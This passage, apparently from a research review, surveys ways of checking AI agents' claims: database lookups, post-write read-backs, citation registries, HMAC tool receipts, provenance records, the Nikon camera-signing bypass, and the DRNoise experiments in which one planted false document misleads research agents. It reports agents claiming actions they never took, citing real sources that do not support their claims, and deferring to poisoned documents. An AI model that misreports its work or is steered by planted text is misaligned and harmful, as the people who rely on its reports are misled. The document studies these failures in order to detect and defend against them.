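The difference matters for a gate, whose main task is to catch unsupported claims. Suppose fact-checkers find 80 of 100 claims supported, and a tool accepts 70 of those along with 11 of the 20 unsupported ones. Its F1 for supported claims is 0.87, but it agrees with the fact-checkers on only 79 claims and catches only the other 9 unsupported ones. A tool that accepted every claim would also score 0.87 if 77% of the claims were supported. The F1 for supported claims therefore can't show how well RealTiCheck catches unsupported ones.

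The fact-checkers also worked with the evidence available that day, so even perfect agreement would not have proved the claims true. Deepak Kumar, the study's senior author, told the university's news service, "We are not saying that the claims are true or false." The tool reports whether sources support a claim, and those sources may all repeat an early news report that is wrong.

### Why a vector database is an index and not an authority

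A vector database helps a checker find passages by ranking them on similarity to the query. It returns the k nearest passages even if none of them bears on the claim, unless the designer sets a minimum score. The ranking does not depend on who wrote a passage or whether it is still valid. If a colleague's email wrongly summarises the contract as "returns within 30 days", the email may well rank above the contract.

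Any authority a document collection has comes from its documents and the people who choose them. *CAAFC* tries to address this by telling its model to look for primary sources and rank them by authority, not popularity. A firm can also record each contract's start and end dates and search only the contracts in force. Someone has to keep those dates correct, and checking them takes an exact lookup, which similarity search can't replace.

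How strongly a supporting document shows that a claim is true depends on the claim. A clause in a signed contract is nearly conclusive evidence of the return period if the contract is current and no amendment changes the clause, because the parties agreed to be bound by its wording. The same contract is weak evidence that the supplier refunded a return within 30 days, because it records only what the supplier promised to do.

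An empty search result doesn't show whether a claim is true or false, because the search may have missed a relevant document or the collection may not contain one. The raters in *NewsBench* mark a claim as false only when the evidence clearly contradicts it, and otherwise as true, even if the evidence is ambiguous. A gate that followed the same rule would release an invented contract term whenever no document in the collection contradicted it.

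## Tests of authoritative records, APIs and exact checks

A ledger allows a more direct check than a similarity search because the checker can look up an invoice number and get exactly the payments recorded against it, or none.

### From a sentence to a query

To check "Invoice 4471 was paid on 3 March for $1,250", a model or a parser first extracts the fields: the invoice number, the date, the amount and the currency. The sentence doesn't give a year, so that has to come from the conversation. The checker then sends a query, written here in SQL, the standard language for databases:

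`SELECT paid_on, amount, currency FROM payments WHERE invoice_no = 4471`

The query searches only on the invoice number. If it also specified $1,250, an empty result could mean either that nobody had paid the invoice or that somebody had paid a different amount. It is better to fetch whatever the ledger holds for that invoice and then compare the values in ordinary code, as Sauron does with exact values from a log.

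| Result of the query | Verdict |
|---|---|
| One payment of $1,250.00 on 3 March | Verified |
| One payment of $1,520.00 on 3 March | Amount rejected, date verified |
| Two payments of $625.00, on 3 and 10 March | Total verified, date rejected |
| No payment | Rejected if the ledger is complete, otherwise unresolved |
| A time-out or an error | Unresolved |

An empty result can therefore settle a claim here, unlike in a document search, but only if every payment the firm makes goes through this ledger. Database designers call this the closed-world assumption, meaning that anything missing from the database is assumed not to have happened.

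Claims about many records need longer queries. In *Evergreen* (2026), a model translates each claim into a query and a database engine runs it. For a claim that every McDonald's location has several complaints about poor service, the query groups the reviews by location and tests whether each group contains at least two such complaints. The counting is exact, but deciding whether a review complains about service still requires a model.

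Writing such queries is hard for many models. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) contains 53,368 claims based on 80 real databases, with an average of 4.6 million records behind each claim. That is too much data for any current model to read, so models have to compute the answer with a program. More than half of the 30 models tested scored below 55% when choosing between "entailed", "contradicted" and "not enough information". The open models all had fewer than 70 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. The databases contained the answers for the "entailed" and "contradicted" claims, so errors on those claims came from how the models used the data. In the detection formula, these claims have full coverage but a low m.

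The third label covers claims that no query on the database can settle. In a database of Californian schools, these include claims about homeschooling (which no table records), which town has the most nurturing schools, and what would have happened if a town had opened a new campus. Models often failed to recognise that they should abstain on such claims.

### Correct lookups that answer the wrong question

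Even the short invoice query depends on choices that software can't make by itself. Two suppliers may both have issued an invoice numbered 4471. The ledger may hold both the date a clerk entered the payment and the date the bank sent the money. The $1,250 may or may not include tax, and it may be in Canadian dollars. If the checker picks the wrong record, date or unit, the comparison will be invalid even though the value it retrieves is accurate.

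*DataSTORM* (2026), a system that writes research reports from databases, separates these two kinds of error. One of its developers checked 50 numerical claims by hand. The number matched the cited query's result in 86% of the claims and didn't match in 10%. The query answered the intended question in 94%, and the developer was unsure about the other 6%. The mismatches were mostly between the query result and the written report, so a mechanical comparison could have caught many of them.

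*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) describes software that checks an agent's database query before and after it runs. Before the query runs, the software rejects it if it would change data, uses an unknown table or joins tables in a forbidden way. Afterwards, the software checks whether the query applied the required filters and time period, and whether the result is empty or contains impossible values.

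These checks rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2%. But 14 of the 86 answers that passed during development (16%) were wrong, as were 8 of 24 (33%) on a separate validation set. Both stages use the same definitions of business terms, so if the definition of "revenue" is wrong, the query can return a wrong figure that passes both checks.

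Researchers face the same difficulty when they write the reference queries for a benchmark. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) audited cases in which a model's query and the benchmark's reference query gave different results. It estimates that for 17.5% of 508 questions, the reference query probably expressed the question less accurately than the model's query did.

### Reading a record back after a write

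Besides looking up the executor's claims, the checker can reread a record the executor has changed to see whether the change took effect. A tool's response can be misleading. If the accounts agent sends a payment and the connection times out, the payment may still have gone through, in which case a retry would pay the supplier twice.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built a software wrapper for such cases. Each action has a postcondition, a test of what the records should contain once the action is complete. When the agent records an invoice, for example, there must be a row with the same invoice number and amount that the agent sent. Testing only whether the row exists would miss a partial write that left the amount blank.

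After an ambiguous response, the wrapper waits briefly and reads the record. If the postcondition holds, it reports success. If the postcondition is false, it repeats the action with the same idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving system recognise and ignore a duplicate request. If the result is "unknown", it waits again, because some databases take time to show a change.

The researchers compared the wrapper with plain retries in 300 simulated runs, all with the same small Gemini model. The wrapper significantly reduced duplicate actions, and agents completed about as many tasks with it as without it. The agents without the wrapper were told to retry without checking and to leave out the key. This made them an easy baseline to beat, and it means the main comparison doesn't separate the effect of the check from that of the key.

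The published algorithm can also miss a partial write, because it reads the record only after an ambiguous response. If the tool reports success, the wrapper accepts the report. Reading the record back after every write would catch such writes but require more calls.

Agents often skip this step unless software enforces it. *Soteria* (2026), which describes a system that enforces rules on tool calls, tested Gemini 3 Flash without enforcement on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use. The model broke at least one rule in 21 of them, most often by writing a file without checking it. In one task, it only fetched a list of experiments and wrote a results file. There were no violations with enforcement, but that doesn't show how many files were wrong.

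Reading back a record can block a wrong change only if it happens before the change becomes permanent. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) tests checks made before and after that point. With a PostgreSQL database, the software makes the change inside a private transaction and checks the result before making it permanent. With GitHub, it has to make the change before reading back five fields of the issue, such as its title and labels. A mismatch can then stop the agent from continuing, but the check doesn't undo the change. Since somebody else may also have edited the issue, a match doesn't show that the agent's request caused everything now in the record.

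A read-back that compares the record with the agent's own request also can't catch errors in that request. If the accounts agent misreads an invoice for $1,250 and enters $1,520, the record will contain $1,520 and the check will pass. To catch the mistake, the checker has to compare the entry with the invoice.

### The case for sound external verifiers

The strongest argument for leaving exact questions to ordinary software comes from research on planning. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a system in which a language model suggests a plan and translates it into a form that software can read. External critics then test the plan. If the plan fails, the model tries again. The model can also help experts write down the facts and rules that the critics use, but it doesn't decide whether the plan is valid.

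The guarantee comes from using sound critics, meaning critics that accept only plans that meet the stated conditions. For a batch of payments, the conditions might be that the total stays within the account balance and that no invoice appears twice. In the residual-error formula, a sound critic has d = 1 for violations of those conditions, so the residual error is zero however unreliable the model is. Retrying is also safe, because no plan that violates them can pass the critic, however many attempts the model makes. This argument doesn't depend on the title's claim that models can't plan, which dates from 2024, when models were much weaker.

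The guarantee covers only what somebody has written down. If no rule forbids paying disputed invoices, a sound critic will accept a plan that pays one. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) notes that nobody can write adequate rules for tasks that rely on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people can't fully spell out. Judging whether a reminder to a late-paying customer is firm without being rude is one such task. The paper adds that without a sound verifier, it is easier to mistake a language model for a competent critic, because nothing exposes its errors.

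The developer of a rule-based citation checker makes a similar case for factual claims. Software can determine whether a DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, resolves and whether a quotation appears in the cited document, so asking a model adds uncertainty for no benefit. On this view, software should settle these questions first and leave the model a narrower one, such as whether a passage supports a claim.

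The developer tested a simple version in two simulations of 100 episodes each. Every citation started with 100 points and lost some for its age, for features of its web domain and for suspicious content. The checker rejected citations that fell below a threshold and logged the reasons. In the first simulation, which used only citations that a person had verified, the checker accepted every citation, with an average score of 96.59.

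The second simulation drew at random from 50 verified and 50 fabricated citations, which gave about 48 verified and 52 fabricated ones. The checker rejected 19, all of them fabricated, so its precision was 100%. But it accepted the other 33 fabricated citations, so its detection rate was only 37% and its F1 was 0.54. About 41% of the accepted citations were fabricated, compared with 52% before the check.

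The developer acknowledges that the setup was artificial, and the study has not been peer reviewed. The developer wrote the fabricated citations by hand, their ages followed a different pattern from those of the real ones, and the keyword rules targeted obvious conspiracy material. Invented health claims without such keywords often passed. However, the log showed why each one passed, which is harder to establish when a model makes the mistake.

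This result is weak evidence against exact checks in general, because the simulated checker never looked up the citations. Like a model without a reference, it judged them by their appearance, but it used fixed rules. The developer suggests querying a publication registry as an improvement, which would add evidence that tuning the penalties could not.

### How many questions a rule can settle

In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026) used a simulated online shop to examine what software can settle when it has good records. Before each conversation, the software set a target cart (the products and quantities that a simulated customer wanted) and when the customer would first mention each product. Eight open models each served as the shopping assistant in 160 trials.

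The researchers classified how a checker could answer ten questions about a finished trial at each of four levels of evidence. The counts below come from their classification.

| Evidence kept | Rule alone | Rule and model | Model with evidence | Not verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final cart, compared with the target | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Transcript, including tool calls | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Transcript, target cart, product catalogue and reason for ending | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
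| All of these and the simulator's own records | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

A rule can use the final cart alone to determine whether the cart is exactly right and whether an error involves missing or surplus items. It can't determine either from the transcript alone, which is far longer but doesn't contain the target. Adding the target and the other shop records to the transcript makes it possible to measure progress during the conversation and to distinguish a customer who gave up from a conversation that ran out of turns. A rule can also answer a fifth question, whether a search found the products the customer had asked for by then, but this requires the schedule of requests.

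The questions that need both a rule and a model mostly involve checking language against records. In one trial, the assistant told the customer that it had added a cap and a beanie to the cart. A model identified this as a claim about an action, and software then found no matching tool call before the message. Across the eight assistants, 5% to 16% of such claims had no matching action, and 1% to 5% of claims about prices, stock or cart totals were wrong.

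Exact comparison couldn't settle claims about what a product is like, so a model compared them with the catalogue. One assistant, for example, described liquorice twists as "slightly crunchy" when the catalogue called them chewy. Error rates for these claims ranged from 5% to 25%, the highest of any category. Nobody has compared the model's judgements with human ones, so this range is less certain than the figures for prices.

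The table classifies what a checker could verify and doesn't measure how often it would be right. It also depends on records that exist only in a simulation. A real shop doesn't know in advance which cart the customer wants, and real customers change their minds or would accept any of several products. Without the target cart and the schedule, a rule could answer fewer of the ten questions.

### Checking gene descriptions against biological databases

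*GeneAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses authoritative records to check descriptions of gene sets. Given a list of genes, GPT-4 proposes a biological process they share and explains its reasoning. A checking agent splits this output into claims, for instance that KRAS and several other genes take part in a signalling pathway. It uses the gene names to query 18 expert-maintained databases through four APIs, then labels each claim as supported, partially supported or refuted. GPT-4 revises its answer accordingly.

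The gene names make the lookup exact, but a model still has to judge whether the functions it retrieves match the claim. The agent marked 84% of 15,903 claims as supported, 1% as partially supported and 8% as refuted, and gave no clear verdict on about 7%. People reviewed its decisions on 132 of these claims, from ten randomly chosen gene sets, and found 92% correct. They judged whether each decision followed from the evidence retrieved, so this figure doesn't measure the databases' accuracy.

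The final descriptions improved only slightly. On 1,000 gene sets from one collection, their average similarity to the accepted names was 0.705, compared with 0.689 for GPT-4 without the checks. On two smaller collections, the scores rose from 0.708 to 0.761 and from 0.722 to 0.736. Wang and colleagues blocked sources that would have returned the accepted name directly. The comparison does not separate the effect of the databases from that of a second round of revision.

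Wang and colleagues traced some of the worst results to two causes. In some cases, the agent rejected a correct name because the databases were too limited. In others, it accepted a wrong name because it had consulted an unsuitable database. A record in such a database may be accurate but irrelevant to the claim.

### Whether a citation exists and whether it supports the claim

Citations seem ideal for exact checks because large registries list most academic papers. In *Hallucination Detector* (2026), a model splits a reference into title, authors, venue and year. Software then searches Semantic Scholar, an index of more than 200 million papers, and scores how well each field matches the closest papers it finds.

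Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, classify a reference as fake if no matching record exists or if any field conflicts with the record. Their rules have to allow for ordinary variation, such as initials in place of first names, or a preprint that a journal published a year later. GPTZero, an existing detection tool, caught 72% of 467 faulty references from real manuscripts. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, reviewed five other tools and found that they misread references, relied on incomplete records and gave inconsistent results. An unmatched reference may therefore be genuine. *CiteAnchor* (2026) notes that two large machine-learning conferences passed flagged references to human reviewers.

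These lookups establish whether a paper exists and whether the reference describes it correctly, but not whether the paper supports the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) measured this difference in 4,863 citations that three AI models produced while answering open biomedical questions. In one answer, a model gave a vaccine's efficacy as about 91% and cited an article by its number in PubMed, an index of medical literature. The efficacy figure was roughly right, but the number belonged to a real ophthalmology article that never mentions a vaccine.

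About 35 of the identifiers, or 0.7%, didn't exist. Jeong's first count was more than ten times too high because the software treated temporary refusals from an overloaded service as missing records. This is the practical reason to mark a time-out as unresolved.

A model then checked the title and abstract of each real source and classified 15.9% of them as not supporting the claim they were cited for. A second model classified 10.6% that way. By these estimates, a tool that checked only whether sources exist would have caught between 5% and 7% of the bad citations, because nearly all of them pointed to real papers.

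The support figures are much less certain than the existence figure. When people without medical expertise checked a sample, they flagged fewer citations, and they agreed with the models less than the models agreed with each other. The models also rated a large share of citations as "partially supports", and counting these as failures would raise the error rate considerably.

Jeong also had a model write reference answers to the questions. Nearly all the citations in those answers existed, but about 74% of the ones examined didn't support their claims. Jeong therefore didn't use the answers as a source of correct citations, although every citation might have passed a registry lookup.

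## Tests of provenance validators

A publication registry can show that a cited paper exists, but no registry lists whether a supplier signed a particular PDF or whether an agent ran the search it describes. To check these claims about the history of a file or an event, a validator needs a record made at the time and a way to tell whether anyone has changed it since.

### Hashes, signatures and message codes

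A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one digit gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If the firm stored the contract's hash on the day of signing, a validator can tell whether the file has changed since. But anyone can compute a hash, so a person who can replace both the contract and the stored hash can make a forgery match.

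A digital signature prevents this by using two keys. The signer computes the signature from the file's hash with a private key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, but the public key can't produce new signatures. A certificate, a statement signed by an issuer, identifies the public key's owner.

An HMAC (hash-based message authentication code) uses a single secret key K, which it mixes into the hash of a message m:

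HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ b) ‖ H((K ⊕ a) ‖ m))

Here H is the hash function, a and b are fixed public constants, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and ‖ joins them end to end. An HMAC is quick to compute, but anyone who has the key to check one can also forge one. This is acceptable when a system checks its own records, but less suitable for an outside auditor, who would need the key and could then forge records.

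To check the accounts agent's claim that "the attached PDF is the signed version", the validator recomputes the hash of the signed part of the file and tests the signature against it. It then checks whether the certificate names the supplier, comes from an issuer the firm trusts and is still valid.

| What the validator finds | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A valid signature from the supplier, covering the whole file | Verified |
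| A signature that doesn't match the file's contents | Rejected |
| A valid signature, with changes that somebody appended later | Unresolved until someone compares the two versions |
| A valid signature from an unknown certificate | Unresolved |
| No signature data | Unresolved |

The third case can occur because the PDF format allows software to add changes after the signed part without altering it. Even in the first case, the signature shows only that someone with the supplier's private key signed exactly these bytes. The file could still be last year's contract, with a return period that no longer applies.

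### A receipt for every tool call

In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) applies the same idea to an agent's actions. In Basu's NabaOS system, the software that carries out tool calls writes a receipt for each one. The receipt contains an ID, the tool's name, the time, the number of results, a few extracted facts such as names or prices, and hashes of the arguments and the raw output. The software adds an HMAC, using a key that the model never receives. Unlike Sauron's receipts, which store a verdict with its evidence, NabaOS receipts record only that a call happened and what it returned.

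Suppose the accounts agent writes, "I looked up invoice 4471 in the ledger, and it shows a payment of $1,250," but never ran the query. If it invents a receipt ID, the validator finds no such receipt and rejects the claim. If it cites a real receipt for invoice 4417, the ID exists and the HMAC is valid, so the validator also has to compare the arguments. It can hash the query described in the claim and compare the result with the hash in the receipt. In the published steps, Basu compares counts and extracted facts but does not mention the arguments, so the wrong receipt might pass if both payments were for $1,250.

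The HMAC may contribute less here than the design suggests. The software keeps the receipts itself, so looking up an invented ID would expose the false claim even if the receipts were unsigned. The HMAC is useful when somebody might alter the stored receipts, but the published formula leaves out the result count and the extracted facts. Somebody with access to the store could change a count from 3 to 5 and the HMAC would still be valid, although Basu writes that it would not be. An auditor with the raw output could still detect the change, because the HMAC covers the output's hash.

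A checker couldn't read the output from a hash alone. That could be a serious limitation, because Sheshanarayana and Goli recovered most lost judgements only when they restored the exact evidence.

### How well receipts catch false reports

NabaOS asks the model to label each claim in its reply with one of six types, and the type determines the check.

| Type of claim | Check |
|---|---|
| Direct tool output | Compare the claim with the receipt |
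| Inference from tool output | Confirm that the facts it starts from are in the receipt |
| Comparison or analogy | Confirm that the comparison is valid |
| Statement from an outside source | Confirm that the agent fetched the source |
| Absence ("no payments found") | Confirm that the tool returned nothing |
| No evidence | Flag as unverifiable |

Between 85% and 92% of replies included the labels, depending on the model. The system treats a reply without them as having no evidence.

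Basu tested the system on 1,800 simulated cases in four languages. In 1,200 of them, Basu had inserted an error into a correct reply. The table compares the system's detection rates with those of a small classifier that looks for warning signs in the reply, such as how often the reply refers to tools.

| Inserted error | Receipts | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% | 65% |
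| Wrong number of results | 87.6% | 71% |
| Wrong fact from a result | 89.1% | 68% |
| Inference presented as a fact | 82.3% | 72% |
| False claim that nothing was found | 91.3% | 60% |
| Source that the agent never fetched | 78.4% | 58% |

The paper reports an overall detection rate of 91% and a false-alarm rate of 4%. The 91% doesn't match the breakdown by error type, because the six types have 200 cases each and their detection rates average 87%. The validator also missed 5.8% of the invented calls, which is odd because looking up a receipt that doesn't exist should always fail. It may sometimes have failed to recognise that a sentence described a call, but the paper doesn't explain these cases.

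Another baseline compared each claim with the original tool output by similarity of meaning. It caught 52% of the errors and raised false alarms on 18% of the clean cases. Because this baseline also had the tool output, NabaOS's lead probably comes largely from comparing exact values, though NabaOS also had the model's labels. None of the inserted errors involved an altered receipt, so the experiment can't show whether the HMAC improved the results.

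Checking each reply against stored receipts added about 12 milliseconds, and Basu gives the overhead as under 15. If an outside agent has run its own tools and left no receipts, the validator has to fetch the cited web pages again, which adds 200 to 500 milliseconds. Zero-knowledge proofs, the alternative in the paper's title, take minutes per query. They can show that a particular model produced a particular output, but not that the output is right.

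Claims in the system's highest category, "fully verified", were correct 98.7% of the time. Most of the errors came from tools that returned wrong data. An agent that can run its own code could print a line that looks like a ledger entry and get a valid receipt for it, so a validator should also check that the receipt names the ledger as the tool.

### A format for outside auditors

*Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a common record for auditors who may need to check claims from several companies' agents long after the agents made them. Its four claim types, like Basu's categories, come from classical Indian theories of knowledge.

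| Claim type | Check | Does it need a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Fetch the source record and compare the value | No |
| Citation | Fetch the source, compare its hash and look for the quoted words | No |
| Inference | Apply the stated rule to the stated premises again | Only if no program can apply the rule |
| Analogy | Recalculate the similarity to the reference case | Only if no fixed formula measures the similarity |

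The accounts agent's statement about the payment would be a measurement claim, and its statement about the return period would be a citation claim. Because the citation check only looks for the quoted words, an agent could quote "The supplier ships within 30 days of the order" as evidence for a 30-day return period and pass. The check can also be too strict. It must reject a citation if the source's hash has changed, so correcting a spelling mistake elsewhere in the contract would make an accurate citation fail.

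When a model has to judge an inference, the record stores the premises, the verdict and the model's name. An auditor can repeat the judgement but may get a different answer. The analogy check has a looser setting that counts a claim without a recorded similarity score as verified if the software can calculate one, whatever that score is. Kadaboina advises regulated firms not to accept such results.

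Kadaboina specified the format and tested the software behind it, but did not try it on working agents. A model checker, a program that explores every state a design can reach, examined 38,563 states of small versions of the system. It found no violations of the design's rules, including the rule that a claim must have a verification entry before anyone sees it. The software also passed 84 tests. A worked example about insurance pricing used stand-ins for the applicant's records, the pricing rule and the policy document. These results are good evidence that the record-keeping follows its rules, but they do not include a detection rate.

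The paper's one experiment with language models tests the alternative, a panel of models that review code. The experiment used two sets of programming exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. By majority vote, three Anthropic models flagged as defective 5% of the supposedly correct reference solutions in HumanEval and 42% of those in MBPP. Part of the gap arose because some of the MBPP solutions had real defects that its tests missed.

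### When the model writes its own provenance

In Basu's system, ordinary software writes the receipts, while many other systems rely on the model to identify where a claim came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, classifies such self-reports as the weakest kind of provenance because a model can cite a passage that doesn't support its claim.

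In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write better provenance records. The model answers questions about images using tools that, for example, read text, count objects or search the web. With each sentence of its answer, it records the tool call the sentence relies on, the relevant evidence, and whether the sentence quotes that evidence, condenses it or draws an inference from it.

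One question was when a manufacturer shown in a picture had entered motorcycle racing. The records linked the manufacturer's name to an image description and the year to a web search. They also showed that the model had run a text-reading tool, but the tool's output supported none of the model's sentences.

In the last stage of training, a verifier checked that each cited tool call existed, that the evidence was authentic and that it supported the sentence in the stated way. A single bad record set the whole answer's reward to zero. A second reward encouraged the model to make only tool calls it would later cite. All the versions below started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, and those in the last two rows were each trained without one of the rewards.

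| Training | Answers correct | Traceability | Provenance F1 | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use only | 70.9% | – | – | 4,949 |
| Tool use and provenance records | 73.6% | 77.5% | 70.7% | 4,034 |
| The same, then both rewards | 78.2% | 93.6% | 90.5% | 3,486 |
| Without the traceability reward | 74.6% | 91.7% | 82.8% | 3,839 |
| Without the citation reward | 75.1% | 87.3% | 79.3% | 4,251 |

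Requiring records made the answers somewhat more accurate, and the rewards improved both the answers and the records. Removing the traceability reward lowered traceability by only about 2 points, while removing the citation reward lowered traceability by 6. This may be because the citation reward counts a call only if the call appears in a valid record, so this reward also encourages valid records.

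A language model did part of the judging, so the traceability figures are less certain than they would be with an exact comparison. Yu and colleagues also point out that a valid record shows only that the evidence supports the sentence. The model that wrote the sentence may have arrived at it in some other way.

Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) used a more mechanical test in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*. They work with journalists who are extracting officers' names from about 1.5 million pages of police records and need to know which passages to check. The researchers asked three models which sentences in a document had led to an answer, then repeated the original question with only those sentences as the source. If the answer stayed the same, they called the provenance verifiable.

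Across five datasets, the selected sentences reproduced the answer in an average of 74% of cases for GPT-4o, 65% for GPT-4o-mini and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. They therefore failed in 26% to 47% of cases, depending on the model, or a little over a third on average. Lin and colleagues say that roughly half of model-written provenance is unverifiable, which is higher than their own results support. These are older models, and newer ones might do better.

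The researchers' own program, BLIP, finds the sentences by trial. It divides the text into blocks, ranks them by relevance and looks for a small group that reproduces the answer. It then removes sentences as long as the answer stays the same. The final selection always reproduces the answer, because the program keeps only selections that do. On average-length documents from one dataset, removing sentences one at a time from the full text took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as asking the original question. BLIP costs about as much as asking the original question.

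An answer that is verifiable in this sense can still be wrong, because a sentence from a mistaken email will reproduce the same wrong amount. The shortest selection can also leave out necessary evidence. For example, the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, so the program could present the number 3 alone as the source of that average. BLIP is therefore better suited to finding a name in a long file than to checking a calculation over all of it.

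Each of these experiments tests one link between a claim and its origin. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that covers the complete chain of provenance in an agent's run. For instance, a benchmark built to test whether a passage supports a claim rarely has the correct answers needed to test how an agent's memory or tool calls influenced the result.

They also found no mention of signatures or other protection against later changes in the descriptions of the logging and provenance systems they reviewed. Without such protection, anyone reading a trace has to trust whoever stores it. The survey collected works by following citations from 15 starting points, so it may have missed relevant systems. Signed designs do exist, such as Basu's receipts.

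### Content credentials and Nikon's revoked certificates

Cameras provide a test of signed provenance outside the laboratory. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for content credentials, which are signed records that accompany an image. According to Nikon's camera manual, these records can include the camera model, the date and time, and the photographer. The camera signs the record with a private key, and a certificate lets others check the signature.

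Nikon added photo authentication to its Z6III camera in August 2025, and owners loaded the certificate from the company's online service. Within days, a user named Adam Horshack found a way around it. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, he copied an image file from a camera without the feature onto the Z6III's memory card. When he used the multiple-exposure mode to combine that image with a neutral one, such as a black frame, the camera signed the result as its own photograph.

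Horshack later got the camera to sign an exact copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

The camera had signed an image it hadn't taken. The signature was mathematically valid, and nobody had stolen a key or broken the cryptography. A signature is therefore only as reliable as the rules that decide what a device may sign, and the same applies to software that issues tool receipts.

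Nikon announced on 5 September that it had suspended its C2PA service, in a notice quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). The suspension stopped new users from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could still sign images. Nikon then emailed registered users to say that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, and Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* reproduces the email.

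Revoking a certificate works only if validators check for revocation. PetaPixel reported that online checkers still accepted images from cameras with revoked certificates. A commentary in heise online's *Photo news* suggested that C2PA probably had no plan for a global recall, and urged C2PA members to test one another's camera software for similar faults.

The standard remains in use. Canon (2026) announced a system for news organisations that issues certificates and adds trusted timestamps. If someone steals a key, a timestamp can show which signatures came before the theft. It would not have separated the genuine Z6III photographs from the fakes, because the fault was there from the start. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that none of the credentials from that period can still serve as proof. A validator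 that checks for revocation will now verify neither the genuine photographs nor the fakes, and one that doesn't may still accept the fakes.

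## Experiments in which the reference is wrong

A checker that relied on the Nikon camera's signatures would have approved fakes. Researchers have studied the same problem by leaving the agent unchanged and corrupting what it looks up. Some planted false documents, while others studied faults that arise without ill intent, such as an outdated guideline.

### One false document among true ones

*DRNoise* (2026) is a set of 100 research tasks, each with a clean and a misleading version of the same document collection. The clean version contains two chains of records that lead to the correct answer, although no single record states it. In one task, the agent must find which supplier had a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. It has to combine supplier codes, certificate dates and arrival times to get the answer, Brindle Components.

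The misleading version keeps all of these records and adds one document, a short trade review that names Orison Fabrication instead. The records contradict the review, so an agent that kept checking could still find the right answer.

A single agent searched the collection and answered, with no separate checker. The figures below are means of three runs.

| Model | Correct, clean collection | Correct, one false document added | Conditional deference |
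|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

Conditional deference measures how often an agent switches to the planted answer after the false document is added, counting only tasks it solved with the clean collection. This separates agents that follow the false document from agents that merely get confused. In one GPT-5.4 run, the agent solved 81 tasks with the clean collection. After the researchers added the false document, it gave the planted answer on 68 of them, the right answer on 12 and another wrong answer on one, so its conditional deference was 84%.

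In MiroFlow, another research agent, accuracy with GPT-5.4 also fell, from 70.0% to 22.0%. MiroFlow had different search limits and ran only once, so its smaller loss is weak evidence that its design is safer.

Vector search wasn't the cause either. With BM25, a standard way of ranking documents by keywords, the agent solved only 23 clean tasks, and it switched to the planted answer on all 23. This 100% rate isn't comparable with the 84% above, because the agent solved different sets of tasks with the two search methods.

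In every run with the misleading collection, the agent retrieved at least one true record as well as the false document. But it stopped sooner, after 4.5 searches on average instead of 7.1, and it retrieved a complete chain of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. Stopping early doesn't explain every failure. In one run with a similar question, the agent answered Rook Machining even though it had already found that Rook Machining had delivered a shipment 36 minutes late and that Palisade Coatings met both conditions.

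### How much better instructions recover

The researchers then added instructions to GPT-5.4's prompt and left the misleading collection unchanged. The last column is calculated from the drop in this run, from 81 correct answers to 12.

| Added instruction | Correct answers out of 100 | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | – |
| General instruction to verify | 28 | 23% |
| "Verify" | 67 | 80% |
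| "Enforce" | 64 | 75% |

The general instruction tells the agent to make sure the retrieved documents support its answer and to keep searching after the first plausible answer. An agent that checks for this support can still be wrong, because the false document supports the planted answer.

The "verify" version warns that some documents may be summaries that state an answer directly. It tells the agent to check such answers against individual records and to believe the records if the two conflict. The "enforce" version requires the agent to have at least two independent records before it answers, and also gives records priority over summaries.

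Both versions therefore tell the agent what the false document looks like. In these collections, only the false document states an answer directly, so distrusting documents that do this is nearly enough to identify it. The researchers treat the two versions as tests of what the agent can recover when it knows about the danger, not as fair comparisons with the general instruction.

Better procedure recovered about a quarter of the loss when the agent knew nothing about the fault, and about 80% when it knew which kind of document to doubt. In both cases the collection still contained the truth. I think the 80% figure is still relevant to practice, because a firm often knows in advance that its ledger is more reliable than someone's summary of it, and can tell its agents so. That advice would fail if the false document were itself a ledger entry.

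GPT-5.4 could usually resolve the conflict when the researchers supplied all the relevant records in the prompt. It answered 91 of 100 tasks correctly despite the false document.

### A second agent that searches the same collection

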